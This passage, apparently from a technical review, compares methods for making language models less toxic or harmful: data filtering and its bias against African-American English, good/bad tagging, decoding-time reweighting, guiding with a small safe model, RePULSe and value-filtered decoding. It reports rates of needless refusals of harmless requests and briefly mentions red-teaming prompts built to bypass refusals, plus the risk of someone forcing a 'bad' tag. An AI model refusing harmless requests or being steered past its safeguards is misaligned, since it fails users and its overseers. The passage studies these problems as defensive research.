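The training filter raised the loss more for some demographic groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it did worse on the sentences about actresses than on those about actors. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African-American English had a higher loss before filtering (5.53) than tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English (4.77), and the filter widened the gap.

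Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with methods that act on the output. They applied PPLM, GeDi, further training on nontoxic text and best-of-10 selection to GPT-2. They measured perplexity on nontoxic tweets in African-American English, on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and on nontoxic tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 (an increase of 0.74 nats per token) on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 (1.46 nats per token) on the tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

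They also varied GeDi's strength, and turning it up made its unequal treatment of dialects much worse. With no intervention, the model's perplexity on African-American English was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting they plotted, the ratio was about 400. The gap between the two dialects therefore grew from about 1.1 to 6.0 nats per token.

Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the modified models with GPT-2's own, using 50 prompts in each dialect. More than 80% found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic. They rated continuations from every method except further training as less fluent than GPT-2's. Quality was consistently lower for the African-American English prompts, where all four methods tended to change the subject. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only 100 prompts. Part of the drop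 in quality probably came from applying scorers trained on online comments to tweets.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled data used to train the scorers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words for those groups appear disproportionately often in toxic comments, and the scorers learn to associate the words themselves with toxicity. This leads to many needless interventions on harmless text by or about minorities.

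A test by Welbl and colleagues supports this explanation. They had their most strongly filtered model continue tweets in both dialects. Perspective API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-aligned ones. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Why average fluency hid the losses

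African-American English makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in the corpus that Welbl and colleagues used. If the loss on those documents rose by 2 nats per token and nothing else changed, the average over the corpus would rise by about 0.0014 nats, too little for an operator who looked only at the average to notice a problem.

The perplexity of a model's output has a different limitation, because it measures only text the model generated. A model can score very well by answering a tweet written in dialect with a bland sentence on another subject. Liu and colleagues tested GeDi at ω = 30 and measured an output perplexity of 60, which is high but finite. Xu and colleagues used the same exponent but measured how well the steered model predicted existing tweets. The perplexity was "nearly infinite", and they had to lower ω to 0.3 to get usable numbers. The two groups used different sizes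 of GPT-2, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. At ω = 30 the model could still write fairly readable text while giving almost no probability to much of what people had written.

A filtered model can lose 15 percentage points on LAMBADA while human raters see almost no change, because LAMBADA counts only one particular word as correct, whereas the raters accept any sensible continuation.

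Discarding can hide an even larger loss. Suppose a filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least ε. The model under the filter then gives every text at least ε times its original probability. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n

Welbl and colleagues prove this bound and point out that it holds however biased the classifier is. Even a filter that rejects 99% of all texts about actresses raises the loss on a 1,000-token text about them by at most 4.6/1,000, or 0.0046 nats, per token. Their own best-of-several filter raised the measured loss by 0.09 to 0.13 nats for every group. They warn that these small and similar increases do not show that the filter treated the groups alike. Counting how often harmless texts about each group get through would test that directly.

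### Labelling bad text instead of removing it

Removing text from the training data also removes whatever else a model could have learned from it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested keeping the bad text but labeling it. They put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each sentence or line of code, based on a scorer's rating. The model learned to predict the tags along with the text. To generate text, they started with the "good" tag and blocked the model from producing the "bad" one, so it could not begin a passage that it would label as bad.

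The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the language's official style guide. For comparison, they trained one model in the ordinary way and another on data with the worst documents removed, repeating the remaining text to keep the amount of training equal.

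On the toxicity task, the ordinary model's texts had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Tagging reduced this to 0.0011, about one-thirteenth of the original. Removing documents ranked first or second for safety on every task and beat tagging on code style.

The two methods differed more in capability. Korbak and colleagues measured capability by estimating the KL divergence between GPT-3 and each small model, on the assumption that a model closer to GPT-3 is more capable. Removing documents caused the largest capability loss of any method on personal information and code style. Tagging gave the best combination of safety and capability on toxicity, and no method beat it on both measures on the other two tasks. Training on tagged text also gave slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training on LAMBADA and, after fine-tuning, nearly matched it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

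The exception was code. The tagged model did worse than the ordinary one on HumanEval, which runs a model's programs to see whether they work. The model trained with documents removed matched the ordinary one when each had 100 attempts per problem. Labelling bad text therefore preserved language skills better than programming skills, at least for models of this size.

The experiment also included a smooth method, which weighted each sentence during training by e^{score/β}. It improved safety only slightly and reduced capability significantly. The effect on toxicity may have been weak partly because scores ran from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so even the most toxic sentence kept 37% of the weight of a harmless one. In this comparison, masking a tag that the model had learned to use worked better than mildly reweighting every sentence.

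The tag's position helps explain why such a hard method can do so little damage. Unlike a masked word, the tag comes before the sentence, so the model can work toward an acceptable sentence from the first word. The method can still cause problems when the previous sentences make an unacceptable one almost inevitable.

The safety figures have a weakness because the same classifiers labelled the training text and scored the results. If the toxicity classifier mistook a dialect for abuse, the model would learn to avoid that dialect and its safety score would improve. The paper's capability tests are not broken down by dialect or social group, so they would not reveal this.

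The tags also did not fully protect the model from attack. Another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would draw out toxic text, personal information or badly formatted code. The tagged model resisted better than the ordinary one, but its scores were still getting worse when the ten rounds ended.

### Banning a tag or lowering its probability

A reader of this work proposed on an internet forum that the training text carry many tags instead of two, with separate tags for deceit, criminality, sexual content and various emotions. An operator could then ban a tag or only lower its probability, and could change the setting for each user or partway through an answer. For example, a customer-service system might ban the anger tag, while a novelist's assistant would allow it.

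Suppose the model is about to write the next sentence of the crime novel's kitchen scene and assigns a "gore" tag a probability of 30%. Banning the tag reduces this to zero and moves the distribution at that point by 0.36 nats. If we instead multiply the tag's probability by e^{−2} and rescale, the chance of a gory sentence falls to 5.5% and the distribution moves by 0.19 nats.

Under the proposal, the software can also record the tag's probability before masking it. A sudden rise would warn the operator that a user may be trying to trick the model into forbidden behaviour.

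A commenter objected that a model that cannot produce the "bad" tag would also be unable to explain why something is bad or warn anyone about a danger. The proposal's author replied that the tags should follow the distinction between using language and mentioning it. For example, the sentence 'Alice said "Bob is lying!"' should carry no deceit tag if Alice did say so, because the writer is reporting an accusation and not deceiving anyone. A model with that tag banned could still warn a user that someone else was lying, but it couldn't knowingly make a false accusation. Sexual content would need a different rule that allows brief, clinical language.

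The reply is sound in principle, but it leaves the difficult distinctions to the classifier that labels the training text. The classifiers in the toxicity experiments often failed at an easier one, treating the mere mention of a minority as a sign of abuse. A classifier that rates sentences one at a time may also mark a quoted insult as toxic even when the next sentence condemns it. The author expected large language models to make these distinctions well enough to label the data, but did not test this.

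Another commenter worried that a bug or a leak could let someone switch the model to its worst behaviour by forcing the "bad" tag. The author agreed that publishing a model with a working tag for criminality would be unwise. A developer could instead train a second model to imitate the first with that tag permanently off, but the second model would be bad at writing crime fiction. A permanent ban would therefore be worse for a novelist than an adjustable one.

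### Later tests on larger models

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested a single warning tag on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and inserted the tag at random positions in harmful passages, so that it made up 5% of each passage. They also rewrote harmful pages in an educational style and added examples of refusals and moral explanations to the training text.

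They then used the tag to steer generation with a method called Safe Beam Search, which keeps several partial texts and extends each with its most probable next tokens. For every candidate, it checks how likely the model is to produce the warning tag next. It discards the half for which the tag is most likely and keeps the most fluent of the rest. Because the cutoff is by rank, it removes half the candidates even when all of them are harmless, possibly including the best. An absolute threshold on the tag's probability would avoid these needless removals.

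The experiments included pretrained models with no further tuning. Given the start of a harmful text to complete, the ordinary model went along with it 44% of the time and the safety-trained model 11% of the time. Most of the other results come from models that Maini and colleagues had afterwards tuned on instructions and then on school maths problems, to see whether safety would survive ordinary fine-tuning. They measured the share of harmful requests with which each model complied:

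| Training data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Ordinary text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral explanations | 20.0% |
| The same plus the warning tag | about 8% |

Removing all but the safest text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. Korbak and colleagues had found that removing bad documents was one of the safest options, but they tested how often a model produced bad text, not how a tuned model handled harmful requests. A filter on the training data can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

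The tag was much less effective when it was added late. When Maini and colleagues introduced it only during instruction tuning, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests after the maths training, almost four times as many as when the tag had been present from the start. Earlier results are consistent with this. Gehman and colleagues added tags to GPT-2 during further training on about 150,000 documents and saw almost no effect. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging only the last half of the training text left a score of 0.0018 for personal information, compared with 0.0013 for tagging all of it. An operator therefore cannot count on the same results from adding a tag to an existing pretrained model.

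There is less evidence on capability. Maini and colleagues report that the safety-trained models did about as well as ordinary ones on nine standard tests. Seven of these are multiple-choice tests, which researchers usually score without having the model write anything, so they would reveal little about how Safe Beam Search affects written answers. Maini and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of needless refusals. They mention a modest loss of helpfulness in the introduction, but in a later section they find no such loss on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

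*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports only "a marginal effect on general capabilities" from adding synthetic text to the pretraining data, and predicts that minor changes to the method will address it. The method does not mask or reweight the model's output, so the result helps estimate how much capability a model loses when developers change what it learns, but not how much it loses when they ban or discourage a tag while it is writing.

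## Experiments that vary the strength of reweighting

Most of the toxicity experiments tested each method at only one strength, so they could not show how a weaker or stronger version would have performed. Later studies varied the strength, but most of them used models already tuned to follow instructions, so the results may not carry over to models with only pretraining.

### A better curve or another point on the same one

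Suppose a reweighting method leaves 10% of answers harmful and solves 80% of a set of problems at λ = 1. At λ = 3 it leaves 4% harmful and solves 70%. A new method that leaves 7% harmful and solves 74% does not improve on the old one, even though it is safer than the first setting and more capable than the second. An operator could get 7% harmful and 75% solved by applying the old method at λ = 1 to a random half of requests and at λ = 3 to the rest.

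If the new method solved 78% at the same level of harm, it would beat this random mixture. Its result might still lie on the old method's trade-off curve, because that curve can lie above the straight line between two settings. Checking this would require running the old method at λ = 2.

At a given level of safety, a *better curve* gives more capability than any setting of the old method. Finding a better point on an existing curve can still help an operator a lot.

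### Mixing a tuned and an aligned model

Like reweighting, alignment training often aims to maximize a score minus a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. Trying a different penalty weight normally means training again. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposed DeRa, a method for approximating the effect of other weights without retraining.

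DeRa needs the model from before alignment training, which serves as the unmodified model, and the model from after it. In the experiments, developers had already tuned the first one on example answers. By the reweighting formula, ideal alignment training multiplies each text's probability by e raised to its score divided by the penalty weight. The ratio of the two models' probabilities therefore gives the score, apart from a constant, and DeRa raises that ratio to a power:

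new probability of a text ∝ p(text) × ( a(text) / p(text) )^λ

Here p is the unmodified model and a is the aligned one. Setting λ to 0 gives the unmodified model, setting it to 1 gives the aligned model, and setting it to 2 approximates training with half the penalty. The formula is the same as the DExperts formula, with the aligned model as the expert and the unmodified model as the anti-expert.

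Rescaling over every possible text is infeasible, so DeRa applies the formula to each next token. This is equivalent to adding the two models' logits, with weight λ on the aligned model and 1 − λ on the unmodified model. If the unmodified model gives the token "knife" a probability of 20% and the aligned model gives it 5%, its probability under DeRa is about 10% at λ = 0.5 and 1% at λ = 2.

Like DExperts, DeRa rescales probabilities at every token, so it only approximates exact reweighting of whole texts. Suppose that in the crime novel, both models have the suspect open a drawer half the time and pick up a letter the other half. After the letter, the two models write the same text. After the drawer, the unmodified model has him take a knife 90% of the time and a candle 10%, while the aligned model has him take the knife 10% of the time and the candle 90%. DeRa has him open the drawer half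 the time at every λ, because the models agree on that step. Exact reweighting would have him open it 37.5% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 89% at λ = 2. The error is larger at λ = 2, where DeRa extrapolates beyond both models. The formula also assumes that alignment training reached the best possible result for its objective, but real training only comes close to it.

Liu and colleagues checked the approximation against models that they retrained at each strength. They had T5-Large, an older Google model, summarize Reddit posts at six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, and PaLM 2, a more capable model, chose the better summary in each pair for 1,000 posts. DeRa and the retrained models had similar win rates, even above λ = 1. Both also showed that the original alignment training had been too weak. DeRa matched the retrained models less closely on a second measure, which was how often a model gave a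 higher average log probability per token to the summary that people preferred. The gap on this measure grew as λ rose.

Stronger settings also produced overoptimisation. In a toy test, the researchers rewarded a small T5 model only for writing summaries of a certain length. As λ rose, more summaries had the right length, but their quality fell. In another test, PaLM 2 had to restate a list of arguments without adding to them. In the example Liu and colleagues give, the model invented arguments at λ = 0.011, restated the list properly at λ = 2, and copied it word for word with stray characters in the middle at λ = 5.

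The most useful result for capability came from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. The researchers varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and GPT-4 graded the answers to the 160 questions of MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. The grade was about as high as it got at λ = 1 and only slightly lower at λ = 0.5. They then retrained the model at the strength that corresponds to λ = 0.5 and ran tests with known answers:

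| Zephyr-7B version | TruthfulQA | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 43.6 | 36.5 | 59.8 |
| Retrained at half strength | 54.7 | 30.0 | 61.6 |
| Original alignment training | 57.5 | 12.7 | 59.2 |

TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions. The original alignment training improved that score but reduced the model's accuracy in maths by about two-thirds. The model's chat grade was still close to the best available, so an operator who tested only chat quality would have missed the loss.

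The half-strength model kept 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA with only 27% of the loss in maths. Its chat grade was 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 at full strength. Switching at random between the first and last models in the table would have given a maths score of about 17 at the same TruthfulQA score. The trade-off curve lies above the straight line between those two models, so choosing a moderate strength brings a real benefit.

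All of these results describe a single retrained model. Its setting came from the DeRa sweep, but Liu and colleagues do not report a maths score for the mixture itself. DeRa is designed to approximate the curve that retraining would produce, not to improve on it. Its advantage is that finding a good point on the curve takes less computation. However, it runs two models for each token, which doubles generation time and memory. Averaging the two models' parameters avoids this but gave worse chat grades.

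### Steering only the uncertain tokens

DeRa changes the distribution at every token where the two models disagree, whether or not a change is useful there. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reweights only at steps where the model is uncertain. At each step, the method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the method reweights the ten most probable tokens by e^{λ × value}. Otherwise it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

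The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 nats for most models. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 nats and three have 1.10, so the method steers roughly when three or more tokens are about equally likely. Choosing which tokens to steer by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, choosing the first tokens of each answer, or choosing by how far back the model's attention reached. Steering the first tokens worked nearly as well on harmful requests when few tokens were steered, but worse on ordinary requests. Value-filtered decoding, covered in the next section, uses estimated value instead to decide when to intervene.

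Skipping a token adds nothing to the KL divergence and protects the model's confident choices from errors in the value estimate. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 97% and a wrong one 0.1%. If the value estimate errs by 7 points in favour of the wrong token, reweighting at λ = 1 makes the two about equally likely. The average scores in these experiments spanned about 40 points, so an error of 7 is possible. However, the rule also lets a harmful token through if the model is confident about it.

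Mudgal and colleagues trained their prefix scorer to predict the final score from every prefix, but Hu and colleagues require only that their value estimates, averaged over an answer's tokens, match its final score. Using these estimates to steer every token of Qwen3-1.7B raised the average score on ordinary instructions from 3.1 to 5.5. But many sets of token values have the same average, so the estimates need not equal the true values, and proofs that rely on the true values don't cover this method.

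They tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, from Alibaba, and Llama 3.2, from Meta, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tests were 330 harmful requests, 805 ordinary instructions from a set called AlpacaEval, and the 817 TruthfulQA questions, with answers of up to 256 tokens. The main judge was a reward model from the same family, Skywork, as the one they used to train the value estimators, so the two may share errors. As a check, they had GPT-4o grade 100 answers per test from 1 to 10. These are its grades for the pretrained models, with the developers' own tuned versions for comparison:

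| Model and test | Unmodified | Every token steered | Uncertain tokens steered | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary instructions | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary instructions | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
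| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary instructions | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

In nearly every case, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results. Harmful requests required steering a larger share of tokens than ordinary ones, because the models were less certain how to continue them. With steering, the pretrained Qwen models matched or outperformed their tuned versions, but the pretrained Llama models stayed well behind theirs. The pretrained Llama models repeated themselves and copied the prompt more often, and reweighting can only choose among the model's own candidate continuations.

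On Qwen3-4B, steering fewer tokens lowered the grade on harmful requests by 0.22 and raised it on ordinary ones by 0.51. Steering every token more gently might have had the same effect, so this result doesn't show that steering fewer tokens gives a better trade-off. Hu and colleagues found better evidence in a test that varied both λ and the share of tokens steered. Raising λ sometimes made the Qwen models' answers to ordinary instructions much worse when every token was steered, but with fewer tokens steered, λ could go higher and the models reached better scores than under full steering. This suggests that steering fewer tokens does improve the trade-off, at least for scores from a reward model on 100 prompts per test.

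It is weak evidence about general capability. AlpacaEval contains some maths and programming, but the judges graded overall quality and did not mark answers right or wrong. GPT-4o also combined harmlessness, helpfulness and detail in a single grade. Zephyr's results show that a model can lose most of its accuracy in maths while its grades from this kind of judge do not fall.

The savings in computation are clearer. With ten candidates and a value model as large as the language model, full steering takes ten value-model passes for every token. Steering 20% of tokens takes two on average, on top of the language model's own pass. In most settings, this matched the quality of best-of-8, which generates eight whole answers. Hu and colleagues also combined sparse steering with best-of-n. At equal quality, this cut sampling time by factors of 5.5, 9.4 and 18.9 on three models compared with best-of-n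 alone, but roughly doubled memory use.

### A small safe model guiding a large one

A small second model takes less compute to run, but it may make the large model's answers worse. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, fine-tuned TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to stop and refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. They used it to guide three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 7B. They guided a fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model instead, because the guiding and guided models must share a vocabulary.

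The first attempt used a fixed mixture of TinyLlama and Llama 2 13B. When TinyLlama had little weight, the output was not safe enough, and when it had more, accuracy on school maths fell sharply. The paper's method therefore changes the strength of the reweighting during the answer.

TinyLlama drafts three tokens, and the large model evaluates all three in one pass. This technique, *speculative sampling*, normally speeds up generation without changing the output. Here the software accepts or replaces the drafts according to a mixture of the two models:

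mixed score of a token = (1 − α) × P_large(token) + α × P_small(token)

In the ordinary mode, α is 0.3 for the Llama 2 models, and the software considers only tokens that rank high in both models. If this excludes all of the large model's first few choices, it uses the large model's top ten instead. In the safety mode, α is 0.8, and the software considers the top ten tokens of either model.

Suppose the large model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a token that continues the answer and 0.1 to a token that starts a refusal, while the small model assigns them 0 and 0.9. In the ordinary mode, the tokens' scores are 0.35 and 0.34, so the answer continues. In the safety mode, they are 0.10 and 0.74, so the system refuses.

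After every seven tokens, the software calculates the share that came from TinyLlama's accepted drafts. The threshold starts at 0.6, so the software stays in the ordinary mode if at least five of the seven tokens were accepted drafts, and otherwise switches to the safety mode. Each time the mode stays the same, the threshold falls by 0.1, which makes a late switch to the safety mode less likely in an ordinary answer.

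The count measures disagreement between the models, which can have causes other than danger. TinyLlama is very weak at maths, so it may fail to predict the steps of a hard problem, and the software would then give it more control where it is least competent. On average, the models matched more often on school maths than on harmful requests, but the software could still switch by mistake on individual problems.

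Wang and colleagues tested safety on 330 harmful requests designed to get past a model's refusals, with another language model, Qwen-max, as the judge. For comparison, they fine-tuned three of the large models directly with the same kind of safety data. The table gives maths scores and the share of harmful requests that succeeded, both in percent:

| Model | Maths: unmodified | Maths: guided | Maths: fine-tuned | Harmful: unmodified | Harmful: guided | Harmful: fine-tuned |
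|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.9 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 34.2 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3 | 26.5 | not tested | 32.4 | 5.5 | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B | 24.6 | 22.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 | 10.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8 | 75.2 | 10.3 | 49.8 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

The guided models lost between 8% and 18% of their original maths scores, though Wang and colleagues call usefulness "largely intact". They report scoring the maths answers with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap that suits summaries better than arithmetic.

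Much of this loss also did not show up in chat quality. The guided Llama 2 13B scored 4.36 out of 5 for helpfulness on 1,000 varied instructions, down 1% from 4.40, while its maths score dropped 18%. Llama 3.1 8B's helpfulness score fell more, from 4.23 to 3.93.

Guidance caused few extra refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. According to a judge model, Llama 2 7B wrongly refused 20.0% of these without guidance and 20.8% with it. The fine-tuned version refused 29.6%. With SafeDecoding, an earlier method that mixes in a fine-tuned copy of the large model for the first few tokens, the refusal rate was 28.4%. Guidance also reduced generation time per token by 8% to 29% compared with the large model alone, because the large model accepted many of the drafts.

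On Vicuna, guidance beat fine-tuning on both safety and maths. On Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning was safer and guidance was better at maths. On Llama 3.1, guidance scored 65 points higher on maths and about 4 points lower on safety, but each method is reported at only one setting, so a milder fine-tuning run might have closed the gap. The ranking also changes with the safety test. SafeDecoding barely reduced harmful answers on the test in the table, yet it protected Vicuna better than guidance did on three other sets of requests designed to bypass refusals.

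Wang and colleagues varied both strengths on Llama 2 7B but measured only safety, so there is no trade-off curve for the switching method. Surprisingly, raising α in the ordinary mode from 0.3 to 0.6 increased the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 8.2%, even though it gave the safe model more influence. They suggest that the extra weight made the drafts match more often, so the software switched to the safety mode less often. They list the rate at 0.3 as 4.5% in this test but 5.8% in their main results. The 4.5% may be a copying error, because it is also the figure for the fine-tuned model.

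### Training against rare bad outputs

All three methods have to run whenever the model generates text. Developers can instead try to train the model to produce bad outputs less often. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for this called RePULSe.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and the training program lowers the probability of those that score badly. This works less well as bad answers become rare. If one answer in 10,000 is bad and the program samples 1,000 answers per update, only about one update in ten includes a bad answer.

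RePULSe trains a second model to write bad answers on purpose. The second model aims at a distribution proportional to

p(text) × e^{−λ × score}

This is the reweighting formula with the sign reversed, where p is the current main model. The second model therefore concentrates on bad texts that the main model might write. Training lowers the probability of these texts in the main model while still optimizing for a high average score. A separate weight sets the balance between the two goals, and a weight of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

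In a toy experiment, the small pretrained model DistilGPT2 wrote only two tokens after a fixed prompt, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swearword. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward.

The larger experiments used two instruction-tuned models. SmolLM, with 135 million parameters, generated outputs of up to 20 tokens, and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters generated up to 100. Zhao and colleagues trained both on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke bad answers. They counted a SmolLM output as bad if its reward was below −5, on a range of about −7 to 7, and a Llama output as bad if its reward was below −7, on a range of about −10 to 10. These strict thresholds missed some bad outputs but excluded most that were merely irrelevant.

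The researchers trained each method at several settings, repeated every run with 5 or 10 random seeds, and joined the best results into a curve. On new prompts, RePULSe had the better curve, though for SmolLM its advantage was mainly where bad outputs were already rare. RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model, because every method got the same number of samples and RePULSe used half of its samples on the second model. Of the four studies, this one compares whole curves most directly.

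One axis of those curves is the share of outputs below the reward threshold, and the other is the average reward minus a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, but neither measures capability as a user would understand it. Zhao and colleagues used the same reward model to train the system, define a bad output and grade the results. They did not test maths, general knowledge or chat quality, and they did not compare RePULSe with any intervention on the output.

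Their test was also too small to detect the rare failures that motivated the work. They point out that even a one-in-a-million failure matters over billions of queries, but they drew 10,000 answers from each trained Llama model. With that many answers, a model that fails once in 100,000 and one that fails once in a million would both usually show no failures.

The advantage also depended on how long training ran. With a weaker KL penalty, the models took longer to converge. RePULSe could still beat the other methods after two passes through the prompts, but it fell far short of what those methods achieved after four. Zhao and colleagues expect that RePULSe would eventually outperform them with much more computation. They also warn that a capable version of the second model, whose purpose is to write harmful text, could do serious damage if it were stolen or leaked.

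## Token cutoffs with a bounded rate of needless intervention

Reweighting at a fixed strength changes the odds at every step where the candidate tokens differ in value, even in answers that would have been harmless without it. In May 2026, Einbinder and colleagues proposed *value-filtered decoding*, which replaces the smooth factor e^{λ × value} with a hard cutoff and limits how many harmless answers it changes. They argue that this disturbs the model less than smooth reweighting does, although hard methods are usually assumed to disturb it more.

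### How the cutoff works

The operator chooses a threshold c between 0 and 1. At each step, the software forbids every token whose value (the chance that the finished answer will be safe) is below c. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities. In the three-token example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 removes A and raises B's probability to 0.75 and C's to 0.25. A threshold of 0.1 leaves all three probabilities unchanged.

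To avoid checking the whole vocabulary, the software draws one token from the unmodified model and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise it draws up to K − 1 more and takes the first that passes. If all K fail, it takes the one with the highest value, even though it is below the threshold. Einbinder and colleagues set K to 40 in their main experiments.

When the value estimates are exact, reweighting is still the way to reach a given average next-token value with the least change to the distribution. In the three-token example, the cutoff raises the average to 0.75 and moves the distribution by 0.92 nats, while reweighting with a λ of about 5 reaches the same average and moves the distribution by only 0.73 nats. Any advantage of the cutoff must therefore come from leaving safe answers unchanged or from working better when the value estimates contain errors.

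### Early and late cutoffs

If the values are exact, any threshold c above zero makes every answer safe, as long as the prompt's value is at least c. A finished answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so the filter always rejects a token that would complete an unsafe answer. The filter also always has a token it can allow, because a partial text with a value of at least c has some next token with a value of at least c. Raising c makes the filter act earlier but can't make the answers safer.

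Intervening earlier can change the model's distribution less. In the crime novel, opening the drawer has a value of 0.05, because the suspect nearly always takes out a knife. With c = 0.01, the filter allows the drawer and blocks only the knife. Cleavers then appear in 20% of chapters, as they did under masking, and the distribution moves by 0.60 nats. With c = 0.1, the filter blocks the drawer, so the suspect always picks up the letter. The distribution then moves by 0.22 nats, barely more than the 0.21 that any complete ban on knives requires. However, the higher threshold also removes the 1% of chapters in which the suspect would have taken a cleaver.

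### The limit on needless interventions

An intervention is needless if the unmodified model would have written a safe answer and the filter rejects one of its tokens. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the share of safe answers affected is at most

c/(1 − c) × E[(1 − p)/p]

where p is a prompt's chance of a safe answer from the unmodified model and E is an average over safe answers. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the limit is about 1.2% at c = 0.1 and 11% at c = 0.5.

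A counting argument gives the same limit. Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe, and c is 0.5. When an answer's value first falls below 0.5, its chance of ending safely is less than half, so on average more of these answers end up unsafe than safe. Since only 100 answers are unsafe, at most about 100 safe ones can be affected, or 11% of the 900 safe answers.

The proof in the paper follows one quantity through each answer:

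S = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p)

Here V is the value of the text so far. By Bayes' rule, S is the probability of that text among the model's unsafe answers divided by its probability among the safe ones. Over safe answers, S is a martingale that starts at 1, so its average stays at 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and is never negative has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a. With p = 0.9, the value can fall below 0.1 only if S rises above 9 × 9 = 81, so this happens in at most 1 in 81 safe answers, or 1.2%.

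An operator can calculate E[(1 − p)/p] from the overall share of safe answers, without knowing p for each prompt. Averaging over safe answers weights each prompt by p, which cancels the p in the denominator, so the expectation equals the unsafe share of all answers divided by the safe share. If 84% of answers are safe, the limit at c = 0.5 is 19%. If only half are safe, as might happen with a pretrained model and provocative prompts, the limit is 100%, which gives no protection.

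A low rate of needless interventions also doesn't mean that the model's distribution is intact, because the limit applies only to answers that were already safe, not to what replaces the unsafe ones. In the crime novel with c = 0.01, the filter never touches a chapter that would have been acceptable, yet cleavers become twenty times as common.

The limit does not require a hard cutoff. In an appendix, Einbinder and colleagues describe a form of reweighting whose strength, λ, changes at each step. λ is zero if the average value of the next token is at least c, and otherwise just large enough to raise that average to c. This method leaves a safe answer unchanged if its value never falls below c, so the counting argument applies here too. It reacts later than the cutoff, since the model can choose a low-value token before the method responds at the next step. The experiments used reweighting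 with a fixed λ, so they compared a selective hard cutoff with unselective smooth reweighting.

### Calibrating an imperfect value estimate

In practice the values come from a small neural network that takes the model's internal state as input, so the operator needs access to the model itself. Einbinder and colleagues trained this network on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 sampled answers per prompt. Its predicted chances of safety were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the part of the answer. With errors like these, S may no longer average 1, and the formula may not hold.

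They therefore choose the threshold c from data. They take 1,000 held-out answers from the unmodified model, keep the safe ones and record the lowest estimated value that each one reaches. They then set c as high as possible without letting more than a target share α of these minimums fall below it. The HH-RLHF dataset gave about 860 safe answers, so an α of 5% allows about 42 of them to fall below c.

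This method, called *conformal risk control*, keeps the average rate of needless interventions at or below α even when the estimates are poor. The guarantee requires new requests to come from the same mix as the held-out ones. With a poor estimator, the operator has to use a more lenient threshold, so more unsafe answers get through.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so with a target of 5%, the filter could change every safe answer on a subject that accounts for 5% of safe answers. Toxicity filters have shown a similar concentration of errors on African-American English.

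### The methods used for comparison

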